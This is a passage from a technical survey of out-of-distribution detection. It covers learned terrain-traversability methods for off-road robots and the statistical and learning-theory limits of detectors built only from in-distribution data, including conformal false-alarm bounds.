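The traversability score τ runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the error is v_thr. The parameter k sets how sharply the score falls as the error grows. Suppose k is 30 and v_thr is 0.1. If a robot is told to walk forward at 1 metre per second and reaches 0.9, its error is 0.005 and its score is 0.95. If it reaches only 0.2, its error is 0.32 and its score is close to 0. A robot can therefore collect some examples of bad ground, but only in places where someone let it try to walk.

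### Why the negatives are missing

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) gives collisions and falls from a cliff edge as examples of OOD data that developers would rather not collect. The danger also limits testing. For *PIETRA* (2024), Cai, Queeney and colleagues left two of their comparison models out of a real-world test with a toy-sized car because unreliable predictions on unfamiliar terrain might have damaged the car.

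Trees and rocks appear in the background of almost every drive, so the robot has plenty of pictures of hazards, but it lacks labels for them. Labeling by hand works less well for terrain than for photographs of cars and deer.

One difficulty is that developers can't label images for every combination of place, season, weather, light and camera settings, all of which change how the ground looks. Seo and colleagues trained a network on about 1,000 hand-labelled images of paved and unpaved scenes, then measured how well it separated traversable from untraversable pixels. The AUROC was 0.99 on paved scenes but 0.76 in snow. Adding two other labelled datasets raised the snow result to 0.95, so broader labelling can help, but people have to do that labelling.

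People also can't always say which ground is traversable. RELLIS-3D, a public off-road dataset, gives each pixel a terrain class, and researchers have to convert the classes into "traversable" or "untraversable" themselves. Seo and colleagues found obstacles labeled traversable because thin vegetation hung over them, and distant grass labeled traversable although a fence stood in the way. The right label depends on the robot too, since high grass that stops a small wheeled car may not stop a legged robot.

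### Unfamiliar or untraversable?

With no examples of untraversable ground, many systems look for unfamiliar ground instead and assume that the two are the same. They often differ:

| | The robot can cross it | The robot can't cross it |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks like ground it has driven on** | More of the same dirt track | Grass that hides a ditch |
| **Looks different** | A ramp, for a robot trained on flat floors | A tree or a cliff edge |

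An OOD detector looks for unfamiliar ground (the bottom row), but the robot needs to avoid dangerous ground (the right-hand column). The detector is correct to flag the ramp as OOD, but the robot makes a mistake if it then refuses to use the ramp. As with the car in snow, the flag is a success in the any-shift setting, but in the model-specific setting it is a success only if the robot's prediction for the ramp is wrong. The hidden ditch causes the opposite problem. It looks like ordinary grass, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar ground would let the robot drive into it.

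### Rebuilding familiar ground

*Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain* (Schmid, Atha et al., 2022) trains an autoencoder on the ground that a vehicle has driven over. The method treats a patch of terrain as risky if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly.

Seo and colleagues argue that autoencoders can make safe but finely textured ground look dangerous, because they reconstruct fine detail poorly. Autoencoders can also reconstruct some things that weren't in their training data, so an obstacle may look safe. When Seo and colleagues tested the method, its AUROC was 0.73 on both their own images and RELLIS-3D. At the best threshold for their images, the autoencoder accepted 40% of untraversable pixels and rejected 25% of traversable ones. Seo and colleagues developed a competing method and gave every method they tested the same type of underlying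 network, so the original system may have done better.

Wild Visual Navigation uses reconstruction error more cautiously, to decide how far to trust a guess about ground that the robot hasn't touched. A pretrained vision network turns each image into features, and the system averages them over about 100 small regions. A second, much smaller network then learns two things from the regions that the robot has walked on: how to rebuild their features and how to predict their traversability score. For every other region, the system assumes a score of 0 but gives this assumption a weight of 1 − c, where c measures how familiar the region looks. If r is the region's reconstruction error, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on walked regions, then c is 1 when r is at most μ, and otherwise

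c = exp[−(r − μ)² / (2(aσ)²)].

The constant a, usually 2, sets how quickly c falls as the error grows. Suppose μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.02. A patch of grass the robot hasn't walked on, with an error of 0.12, has a c of 0.88, so the assumption that it is untraversable gets a weight of only 0.12. A tree with an error of 0.22 has a c of 0.01, so the assumption gets a weight of 0.99. The network learns to predict low traversability for the tree without any label for it, while its prediction for the grass depends mainly on how well the robot walked on similar grass.

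The system also sets its own threshold without hazard labels. It treats regions with a c below 0.5 as untraversable, then picks the threshold that would accept at most 15% of them. This again assumes that unfamiliar ground is untraversable.

Mattamala and colleagues tested Wild Visual Navigation on an ANYmal robot in several outdoor places. In a wood near Oxford, two methods that relied on the shape of the ground marked high grass as an obstacle because it appeared as a spike in their height maps. Wild Visual Navigation marked the grass as traversable, but not the trees. In another woodland test, an operator steered the robot over dirt and loose grass for two minutes, and the robot then reached all eight of the goals it was given on its own, though they were deliberately placed behind trees.

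The longest test was on a footpath in an Oxford park. After less than two minutes of training, the robot followed the path on runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km, with an operator correcting its direction at some junctions. For the 0.5 km run, the researchers raised the parameter *a* from 2 to 3 and let the threshold accept 30% of unfamiliar regions instead of 15%. The robot then headed for patches of mud that looked like the path, and the operator had to intervene.

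The footpath runs also show how much the predictions depend on the demonstration. The robot mostly kept off the grass because the training walk had stayed on the path, although an operator had walked the same type of robot over grass in the same park in an earlier test. This is useful if the owner wants a robot that keeps to footpaths, but a search-and-rescue robot trained the same way would avoid ground it could easily cross.

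### Learning from the unlabelled pixels

Most of each image is unlabelled, and an autoencoder trained only on driven ground doesn't use that part. *Positive-unlabelled learning* uses both the positive examples and the unlabelled ones, which are a mixture of positives and negatives. It can't treat every unlabelled pixel as a hazard, because many show safe ground that the vehicle didn't drive on.

A natural starting point is to train a network to place the features of all driven pixels close to one central point. A new pixel is then traversable if its features land near that point. The trouble is that the network can satisfy this goal perfectly by sending every pixel there, trees included. Seo and colleagues prevent this collapse in two ways and add a third technique to improve the features:

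- **A normalizing flow.** This is a network built from reversible steps that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. If the flow turns features z into u, the density of z follows from log p(z) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂z)|. The last term measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around z. In one dimension, a flow that shrinks everything to a hundredth of its size has a last term of log 0.01, or −4.6. Squeezing all the pixels together therefore carries a heavy penalty.
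- **Clustering.** The method sorts the features of unlabelled pixels into 256 clusters and requires each cluster to receive an equal share. The network can't do this if it gives all pixels the same features.
- **Contrastive learning.** The method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by changing the colours or the crop. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give other images different ones.

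The researchers removed these parts one at a time and measured the AUROC on their own images:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.974 |
| Without contrastive learning | 0.927 |
| With ordinary layers instead of the flow | 0.595 |
| Without the unlabelled pixels | 0.502 |

Without the unlabelled pixels, the method did no better than chance, and at its best threshold it accepted every pixel. The autoencoder reached 0.73 without those pixels, so driven ground alone may be enough for a different design.

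The full method may not meet the ID-only assumption. If only driven ground counts as ID, the unlabelled pixels are a mixture of ID and OOD examples, similar to what image-classification researchers call wild data, so training on them breaks the strict version of the assumption. This matters little in practice, because the hazards are already in the images and nobody has to drive into them or label them.

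On RELLIS-3D, the method's AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for a network trained on the dataset's own hand-made labels. On Seo and colleagues' images, the method and a network trained on three hand-labelled datasets both scored 0.97. The second comparison is more favourable to the new method, which learned from drives in the same conditions as the test, including snow, rain and darkness, while the hand-labelled images from the researchers' own drives covered only paved and unpaved scenes. Both comparisons use recorded images, so they don't measure how well a vehicle would drive using the predictions.

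### Avoiding unfamiliar ground, or falling back on physics

EVORA separates two reasons for caution. A robot may get through a bush on one occasion and get stuck in the same kind of bush on another, so EVORA predicts a distribution of *traction*, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. It plans routes using the average of the worst part of that distribution. If half of the recorded values for a bush are 0.9 and half are 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.55, but the average of the worst 40% is 0.2. Planning with this lower value makes the robot careful on ground that is familiar but unpredictable.

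For unfamiliar ground, EVORA estimates the density p of the features that its traction network computes, also with a normalizing flow. It then rescales the density:

g(x) = (p(x) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. Here a low value is suspicious. If the training densities run from 0.2 to 5.2, new ground with a density of 2.7 gets 0.5, and new ground with a density of 0.1 gets −0.02.

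The simplest threshold is 0, which flags any ground less typical than the strangest patch in the training data. It needs no OOD examples and gives no false alarms on the training data itself. But it depends on a single patch, so if the training drive included one very odd piece of ground, the detector will accept other ground that is almost as odd. Cai and colleagues also suggest using a percentile of the training densities, which would make the detector stricter.

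They tested the benefit of avoiding flagged ground in a simulation built from recordings of two forests, one for training and one for testing. Raising the threshold increased the robot's rate of reaching its goal by up to 30%, but the journeys took longer. They also compared treating flagged ground as having no traction with adding a large penalty to routes that crossed it. The success rates were similar, but the penalty led to faster journeys because it made routes easier to plan.

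The field test used Spot, a four-legged robot, and a model trained on five minutes of walking. The detector used a threshold of 0. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area. Each version of the system made three round trips, or six trials. The robot reached its goals faster with the detector and needed no help, whereas without it the robot sometimes got stuck and a person had to steer it out.

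There were only six trials, and they don't show that the tall vegetation was impassable. Cai and colleagues say the planner couldn't find a way forward because the map was imperfect and traction varied. The penalty may have helped mainly by steering the robot towards simpler routes.

PIETRA, from some of the same researchers, starts from the objection that always avoiding unfamiliar ground is too cautious. It replaces avoidance with a simple physics model and blends the model's prediction with the learned one:

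prediction = (n_phys · p_phys + n · p_learned) / (n_phys + n).

Here p_phys and p_learned are the two predicted traction distributions. The number n is the amount of evidence from training and is proportional to the density of the features, while n_phys is a small constant, such as 12. The physics model's weight falls gradually as n grows, with no threshold between unfamiliar and familiar ground. For example, the weight might be 12/13, or 92%, on unfamiliar ground where n is 1, and 12/132, or 9%, on familiar ground where n is 120.

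The physics model is basic. It assumes that traction falls as the slope gets steeper on hard ground and as the plants get taller in vegetation. With a maximum plant height of 0.2 m, a 0.05 m bush gets a traction of 0.75 and a 0.15 m bush gets 0.25. The model also uses the ground height under each wheel to estimate how far the vehicle will tilt.

For the field test, Cai and colleagues trained the system on ten minutes of driving over flat concrete and artificial turf. A small remote-controlled car then had to cross an indoor arena of 9.6 by 8 metres that contained bushes and a skateboard ramp, neither of which had appeared in training. Each system made 20 runs:

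| System | Failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PIETRA | 1 of 20 | Tilted too far while leaving the ramp |
| EVORA, avoiding unfamiliar ground | 3 of 20 | Left the arena |
| Physics model alone | 4 of 20 | Left the arena twice, tilted too far twice |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the failures show that avoiding unfamiliar ground can also be risky. EVORA left the arena because it took wide turns around the ramp and bushes, some of which the car could have crossed. PIETRA drove through the bushes when they were short and used the ramp when they were tall, and its successful runs were also the fastest. The physics model alone did worse because it overestimated the traction of the concrete, which the learned model had training data for.

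PIETRA still depends on its physics model being correct on the new ground. The tested version had only two terrain types, hard ground and vegetation, and it predicted the traction of hard ground from its slope. This rule would predict perfect traction on a flat sheet of ice. A developer who replaces avoidance with a physics model needs to be confident that the model covers the hazards the robot will meet.

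### Removing unfamiliar objects from a picture

*Anomalies-by-Synthesis* (Jiang, Ancha and colleagues, 2025) states the ID-only assumption more strictly than the other terrain studies. It allows no real or synthetic OOD data in training and assumes nothing about what the OOD data will look like.

They train a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, on off-road scenes without people, buildings or vehicles. Given a new picture, the model produces an edited version that should satisfy two conditions at once:

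p(edited | input) ∝ q(edited) · exp(−λ‖edited − input‖²).

The first factor, q, is higher for images that look like the training data, and the second is higher for images close to the input. The constant λ sets the balance between them. If a vehicle stands on a dirt track, the model tends to replace the vehicle with dirt and leave the rest of the scene nearly unchanged. The detector then flags whatever differs between the input and the new image.

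The model also slightly changes colours across the whole picture, so comparing pixels directly produces many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues instead compare features from CLIP, which depend more on what an object is than on its exact colour, and use another pretrained network to outline the objects. As with other pretrained backbones, the training data for these networks probably included plenty of vehicles and people.

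For testing, they used two datasets with hand-labelled pixels. RUGD has 7,453 labelled images and 24 classes, which they split as follows:

- **In-distribution (16):** eight ground surfaces (grass, dirt, sand, gravel, mulch, asphalt, concrete and rock bed), along with trees, bushes, logs, rocks, sky, poles, fences and signs.
- **Out-of-distribution (8):** vehicle, container or other generic object, building, bicycle, person, bridge, picnic table and water.

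They split the 6,235 labelled images in RELLIS-3D the same way, treating mostly natural features such as dirt, grass and sky as in-distribution, and classes such as vehicles, buildings and people as out-of-distribution.

Jiang and colleagues' split of RUGD into ID and OOD classes doesn't follow traversability, although they describe the eight OOD classes as obstacles. Trees, rocks, poles and fences count as ID, so a perfect detector would accept all of them, but it would flag a bridge that a robot could safely use. In contrast, Seo and colleagues counted trees, poles, fences and bushes as untraversable, along with vehicles and people, when they tested on RELLIS-3D. A good result on Jiang and colleagues' test therefore shows that a detector can find unfamiliar objects, but a robot would still need another system to avoid familiar obstacles such as trees.

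The results are also less clear than the idea. The study uses AUC-PR, which summarises over all thresholds how many flags are correct and how many of the target pixels the detector catches, and a second score, F1*, which stops large objects from dominating the result. The method has two versions, one of which sharpens the CLIP features to match the edges of objects. The table compares them with two simpler detectors that also use CLIP features:

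| Detector | RUGD, AUC-PR | RUGD, F1* | RELLIS-3D, AUC-PR | RELLIS-3D, F1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, with sharpening | 0.709 | 0.599 | 0.568 | 0.540 |
| Diffusion, without sharpening | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.475 | 0.549 |
| Distance to the nearest training example | 0.705 | 0.629 | 0.536 | 0.498 |
| Density model (normalizing flow) | 0.616 | 0.596 | 0.541 | 0.545 |

On each measure, one of the two diffusion versions is the best of these four detectors, but neither version beats both simpler detectors on every measure. A developer with only ID data could not have known which version to choose for each dataset. The diffusion method used for these results is also slow. It takes about 18 seconds per image, and a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 18 metres in that time. A faster way of running the diffusion model cuts this to about 1.8 seconds with a slight loss of accuracy.

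### Season, weather and light

Changes in season and light are usually considered covariate shifts, since grass looks different in winter but is still grass. For traversability, though, the correct label can change too. A slope that a robot climbed in summer may be too slippery under snow. If a detector flags the snowy slope, that may therefore be a useful warning, but if it flags a dry path in evening light, that is a false alarm. Training data from summer afternoons doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

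Weather can also corrupt training labels, so that the trained system rejects too much traversable ground. Falling snow, rain and dust reflect lidar pulses. Seo and colleagues found that their labelling software could treat these reflections as obstacles blocking the camera's view of the driven ground, and delete the positive labels there. They therefore remove the reflections before labelling. Without this step, the trained system rejected 25% of traversable pixels instead of 8%.

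In EVORA, a change of light can cause either a false alarm or a missed detection. The system uses a map of heights and terrain types rather than the image itself, and the map comes partly from a separate image classifier. If poor light makes the classifier label familiar dirt as something rare, the detector may raise a false alarm. If the classifier instead labels something new as dirt, the detector accepts it as familiar. Cai and colleagues warn that changes in light and season could make their system fail, but they don't measure how often this happens.

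When the light or weather changes, the simplest remedy is often to drive the robot again and add the new conditions to the ID data. Wild Visual Navigation needed only about two minutes of driving, though a person had to be there to steer. The new drive still covers only ground that the operator was willing to cross, so it can teach the robot what the path looks like in snow but not what a snow-covered ditch looks like.

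## What can in-distribution data alone guarantee?

An operator's drive over summer paths shows how often a terrain detector would reject ground that the robot can safely cross in summer. It doesn't show how often the detector would accept a snow-covered ditch. Every detector built from ID data alone has this limitation, because its two error rates depend on different distributions. If F is the set of inputs that the detector flags, then

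false-alarm rate = ∫_F p_id(x) dx

miss rate = 1 − ∫_F p_ood(x) dx.

ID examples are samples from p_id, so a developer can estimate the first integral and adjust F until the false-alarm rate is, say, 5%. The second integral contains only p_ood, from which the developer has no samples.

### One threshold, three kinds of OOD data

Suppose x is a sensor reading, scaled so that ID readings follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector flags readings above 1.96 or below −1.96, which make up 5% of ID readings. For each of three OOD distributions, the table shows how many OOD readings the detector catches and how many the best possible rule would catch at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

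| OOD readings | Caught by flagging beyond ±1.96 | Best rule for these readings | Caught by the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | 85% | Flag above 1.645 | 91% |
| N(2, 1) | 52% | Flag above 1.645 | 64% |
| N(0, 0.1²) | Almost none | Flag between −0.063 and 0.063 | 47% |

Readings from N(0, 0.1²) hardly vary, like the signals of someone sitting still, and the detector treats them as the most normal of all. Reconstruction error failed on this kind of signal in the ankle-exoskeleton study.

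The ID readings are the same in every row, so the developer cannot work out which row applies from any amount of ID data. OOD readings could also be almost identical to ID readings, in which case a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 5% of them. Flagging one input in 20 at random also catches about 5% of any OOD data. So without some assumption about the OOD data, the developer cannot guarantee that any detector will do better than random flagging.

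### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

The best rules in the table come from the likelihood ratio, L(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x). Flagging a narrow range of readings around x adds false alarms in proportion to p_id(x) and catches in proportion to p_ood(x). With a fixed limit on false alarms, a developer should flag the readings that add the most catches per false alarm, which are those with the highest L(x).

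The proof compares R, the rule that flags every x with L(x) above some value t, with A, any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. Because their false-alarm rates are equal, the inputs that only R flags and the inputs that only A flags contain the same share of ID data, c. Among the inputs that only R flags, p_ood is more than t times p_id, so they contain at least tc of the OOD data. By the same reasoning, the inputs that only A flags contain at most tc. So R catches at least as much OOD data as A.

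For OOD readings from N(μ, 1), the ratio is

L(x) = e^{−(x−μ)²/2} / e^{−x²/2} = e^{μx − μ²/2}.

If μ is positive, the likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best rule flags all readings above a cut-off. The cut-off is 1.645 because 5% of N(0, 1) lies above it. For N(0, 0.1²), the ratio is 10e^{−49.5x²}, which is highest at 0, so the best rule flags readings close to 0.

The cut-off of 1.645 doesn't depend on μ, so a developer who knows only that OOD readings tend to be high can use the best rule without knowing how high they are. But if that belief is wrong and the readings come from N(−3, 1), the rule catches almost none of them, whereas the two-sided rule catches 85%.

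### What a density threshold assumes

A detector that flags inputs with low p_id(x) uses no OOD data, but it still makes an assumption about that data. If p_ood(x) has the same value everywhere, L(x) is a constant divided by p_id(x), so ranking inputs by low density gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. The two-sided rule above is therefore best for OOD readings spread evenly over a wide range.

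"Evenly" depends on the units of measurement. Suppose x is on a logarithmic scale, like decibels, and a developer converts it to y = e^x. The density of y is p_id(x)/e^x, because the conversion stretches the scale more where x is high. This density peaks at x = −1 instead of x = 0, so a density threshold with 5% false alarms now accepts values of x from about −3.65 to 1.65. It catches 91% of N(3, 1) but only 26% of N(−3, 1), compared with 85% of each before the conversion, even though the sensor and the world haven't changed. The likelihood ratio stays the same, since the conversion divides both densities by e^x.

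*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) explains that, because of this dependence on coordinates, density-based detectors can fail even when they represent the ID data perfectly and each input has only a few measurements. The paper therefore recommends building explicit prior knowledge into the detector.

A worse density model can be a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with ID data from N(0, 1), OOD data from N(2, 1), and a model N(m, 1) of the ID data. The correct model has m = 0, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.86. A model with a huge negative m fits the ID data very badly, but it gives larger values lower density, which ranks them in the same order as the likelihood ratio. This raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible.

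The same thing happened with real features. The researchers fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all the features alike. At every step, the model described the ID features less well, but its AUROC on photographs of new classes rose. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting close-ups of textures. It could often restore texture pictures with added noise, though it had never trained on such pictures.

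One proposed remedy is to test whether an input is *typical* instead of whether its density is high. For 100 sensor readings taken together, the square root of the summed squares is close to 10 if the readings are ID but close to 1 if they come from N(0, 0.1²), so this measure detects the nearly constant signal that passed the density test. The average of the 100 readings would be close to 0 in both cases, so it would barely distinguish them. The ID data give no reason to prefer either measure, so somebody has to choose between them.

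The choice also includes how much detail to model. The researchers imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model of breeds would make every dog look more suspicious than every cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals would do better to model only the two species, but the pictures alone don't show that.

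### A bound on false alarms

ID data can, however, give a precise guarantee about false alarms, whatever the detector and whatever the shape of the ID distribution. The developer sets aside n ID examples that played no part in building the detector and records their scores, s₁, …, s_n. The *conformal p-value* of a new input with score s is

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

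The detector flags the input if p is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. If the input is ID, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, so the chance that the detector flags it at that level is at most 5%.

The 20 ID scores in the first worked example can serve as the set-aside scores. Only one of them, 81, is at least 70, so a new input with a score of 70 has a p-value of 2/21, or 9.5%, and the detector accepts it at the 5% level. An input with a score of 90 has a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, and the detector flags it. With fewer than 19 set-aside examples, every p-value would be above 5%, so the detector would never flag anything at that level.

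The guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have set aside, so the false-alarm rate can be higher with a particular set. With 20 examples, the detector flags only inputs that score above all 20. Its true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if none of the 20 comes from the highest-scoring tenth of the ID distribution, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 999 examples, the true rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of 5% in 95% of cases.

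*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger version of this guarantee that holds for the particular examples the developer has. It also bounds any detector's false-alarm rate at every threshold at once, so a developer can look at the results before choosing a threshold. The classical Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. With 95% confidence, the true rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20 / (2n)) at every threshold, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, this is 3.9 percentage points.

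Conformal p-values can also limit the share of flags that are false. In the first worked example, only one flag in 15 was correct. Suppose the developer checks 100 inputs together and wants at most 10% of the flags to be false on average. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 10%/100, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If k is ten, for example, every flagged input has a p-value of at most 1%. Among 100 ID inputs, about one would have a p-value that low by chance, so about one of the ten flags should be false. The p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same set-aside examples, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds on average over such sets.

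Neither guarantee says anything about misses. A detector that never flags an input has no false alarms and no false flags.

Both guarantees also require the set-aside examples to be a fair sample of the ID inputs the system will meet. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that image collections rarely are. Most collectors choose a list of classes and then gather pictures for each one from search engines or their own cameras. This is not random sampling, and collecting more pictures the same way doesn't fix it. A hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year has something close to a random sample, but only of its own X-rays, and only if they don't change much from year to year. Similarly, a conformal threshold set on treadmill recordings would not have guaranteed the ankle exoskeleton a low false-alarm rate outdoors.

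### When can a detector learn to catch OOD data?

A bound on misses needs an assumption about the OOD data, and learning theorists have studied which assumptions are enough. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, start with a set of possible situations, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. In the simplest case, with no classes to tell apart, a rule's error is

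error = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate,

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm that sees only n ID examples gets close to the lowest error possible for its family of rules, and if the remaining gap shrinks to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for all the situations at once.

Detection isn't learnable if every situation is possible, because the ID and OOD data can overlap. Suppose they follow N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). The best cut-off then depends on π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. It is 1.0 if half of the inputs are OOD, 2.1 if a tenth are, and −0.1 if nine tenths are. The ID data look the same in all three cases, so an algorithm trained only on ID data must use the same cut-off for all of them.

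Fang and colleagues turn this into a test that any learnable situation must pass:

lowest error = (1 − π) × lowest false-alarm rate + π × lowest miss rate, for every π.

The right-hand side is zero in this example, because accepting everything gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses. But no single rule does both, and when π is 50%, the lowest error is 16%, so the example fails the test.

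"Not learnable" means that no algorithm can be sure of approaching the best possible error. A detector can still catch many OOD samples. For example, the two-sided rule catches 85% of samples from N(3, 1), even though N(3, 1) also overlaps with the ID data.

The second, more surprising impossibility result is that detection can remain unlearnable even if no input could be both ID and OOD. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of rules with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures a family's complexity, and a finite one is normally enough for ordinary supervised learning to work. They conjectured that detection would be learnable with such a family if it contained a perfect rule for every situation.

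In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove the conjecture using rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. For example, if ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every OOD input is exactly 0.3172, the rule that flags only 0.3172 is perfect. But a million ID examples would still leave infinitely many numbers unseen, and a learner could not tell which of them is OOD. They show that if all situations without overlap are possible, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, just below the 10% error from accepting everything.

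Further assumptions make detection learnable again. Fang and colleagues identify three cases:

- **The number of possible inputs is finite.** If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, the ID examples eventually include nearly everything that ID data can produce, and the detector can flag the rest. The family of rules must be rich enough to contain almost every possible rule. Digital pictures are technically finite in number, but this doesn't help in practice. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a conservative estimate that a camera could produce at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.
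- **The number of possible ID distributions is finite.** The algorithm can then work out which one it faces. Detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest false-alarm rate and also to the lowest miss rate for every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
- **ID and OOD data together fill a fixed region.** Their combined density must stay between a lower and an upper limit throughout the region, so OOD data can't all hide at a single point such as 0.3172. The family of rules must also contain a perfect rule and not be too complex.

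The last of these resembles the assumption behind a density threshold, that OOD data is spread out.

A more useful condition for real detectors is that every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from anything that ID data can produce. A nearest-neighbour detector with its threshold set to τ accepts every input within τ of a training example, and none of those inputs can be OOD. It therefore never misses an OOD input, and its false alarms fall as the training examples fill in the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this method works for any ID distribution, given enough training examples. If the ID region also has a known maximum size, they can say in advance how many examples are enough.

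That number can be enormous. If the ID region is a line ten units long and τ is 1, ten examples are enough, one in each unit of length. But a ten-dimensional box with sides ten units long contains ten billion unit cells. Real data usually occupy a small part of such a box, so this worst case overstates the number needed, but it shows why the choice of features matters as much as the amount of data.

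Garov and Chaudhuri also find a case that needs no fixed gap. Suppose the ID density p_id can't change faster than a known rate, such as 0.5 per unit of distance. At a point where the density is 0.2, the nearest place where it could fall to zero is 0.4 units away. If OOD inputs appear only where the ID density is zero, none can be closer than that. The detector can therefore accept regions where the estimated density is high enough. Density thresholds rarely come with a guarantee about misses, and this guarantee depends on ID and OOD data never overlapping.

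A developer can't check these conditions with ID data. For instance, the training examples don't reveal τ, because it describes how close the OOD data come to the ID data. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) proves guarantees for the GEM detector that also depend on properties of the data distribution.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) reach similar conclusions in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when they measure success by AUROC instead of error. They find that far-OOD detection is learnable with a suitable family of rules, but near-OOD detection may not be, because near-OOD data can overlap with ID data. They consider near-OOD detection an open question and conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

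### What a classifier's features leave out

These theorems measure distance between inputs, but most detectors measure it between a classifier's features, and training can make the features of different images overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes an experiment in which a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

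Another small network, trained on cars and lorries, labelled dogs as lorries about as confidently as it labelled real lorries. This is the moose problem with real pictures. Unlike the dogs in Long and colleagues' breed experiment, these dogs get a plainly wrong label, and no score based on the classifier's confidence could detect the error.

A network trained on only two or three classes has little need to learn varied features, so the researchers also tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used three OOD collections: photographs of other classes (ImageNet-OOD), plants and animals (iNaturalist), and close-ups of textures. For each combination, they trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier, on both ID and OOD features and tested it on features it hadn't seen. A developer with only ID data couldn't build this oracle. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't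 fully separate the two groups. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible because no detector using those features could avoid it.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the oracle could use only linear boundaries. A linear score can't separate N(0, 1) from N(0, 0.1²) at all, since both are centred on 0, whereas a score based on closeness to 0 has an AUROC of 0.94. A more flexible oracle might have detected differences that the linear one missed. The features also came from the network's last layer before the output, and earlier layers may keep information that this layer discards.

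The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, which shows that the features contained useful information that the detector did not use. Measuring the distance only in a smaller set of directions, chosen using both ID and OOD features, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points out of 100 on average. For the two vision transformers (a newer type of image network), this gain accounted for nearly all of the gap between the distance and the oracle.

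Irrelevant features can make a shift much harder to detect. If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by three standard deviations in one feature, the two-sided rule applied to that feature alone catches 85% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the detector also uses 99 independent features that are distributed identically in both groups, the squared distance from the centre becomes a sum of 100 terms. Random variation in the 99 irrelevant terms hides most of the difference in the other, and the detector catches only about 16% of OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

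Dropping the irrelevant features requires knowing which ones they are. The directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection much worse on textures and on iNaturalist. The detectors Relative Mahalanobis and ViM try to correct for irrelevant features using ID data alone, but they brought little or no improvement with the transformers. The 10-point gain therefore measures how much the missing OOD data would help, and a developer with only ID data couldn't get it from the same features.

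Scores based on the classifier's outputs have a further weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which label is right. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. Classifiers have low confidence on these pictures even though they are ID, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ID pictures, and detection was close to chance.

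Whether these results count as failures depends on the setting. In the model-specific setting, a detector should flag a photograph of several objects if the classifier gets it wrong, so some of the alarms counted as false would be correct. The language example has a similar problem. For a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the output scores missed about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, which is the same share that random flagging would have missed. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a full-spectrum detector should accept most of those pairs.

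Measuring the disagreement between several plausible models doesn't necessarily help either. The researchers point out that this disagreement shrinks as ID data accumulates, but the number of OOD inputs in the world doesn't. In their experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. However, the experiment varied only the network's last, linear layer, which ID data can determine much more easily than a whole network. The seven separately trained networks in the ankle exoskeleton did disagree about unfamiliar movements.

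### Do far-OOD data and richer features solve the problem?

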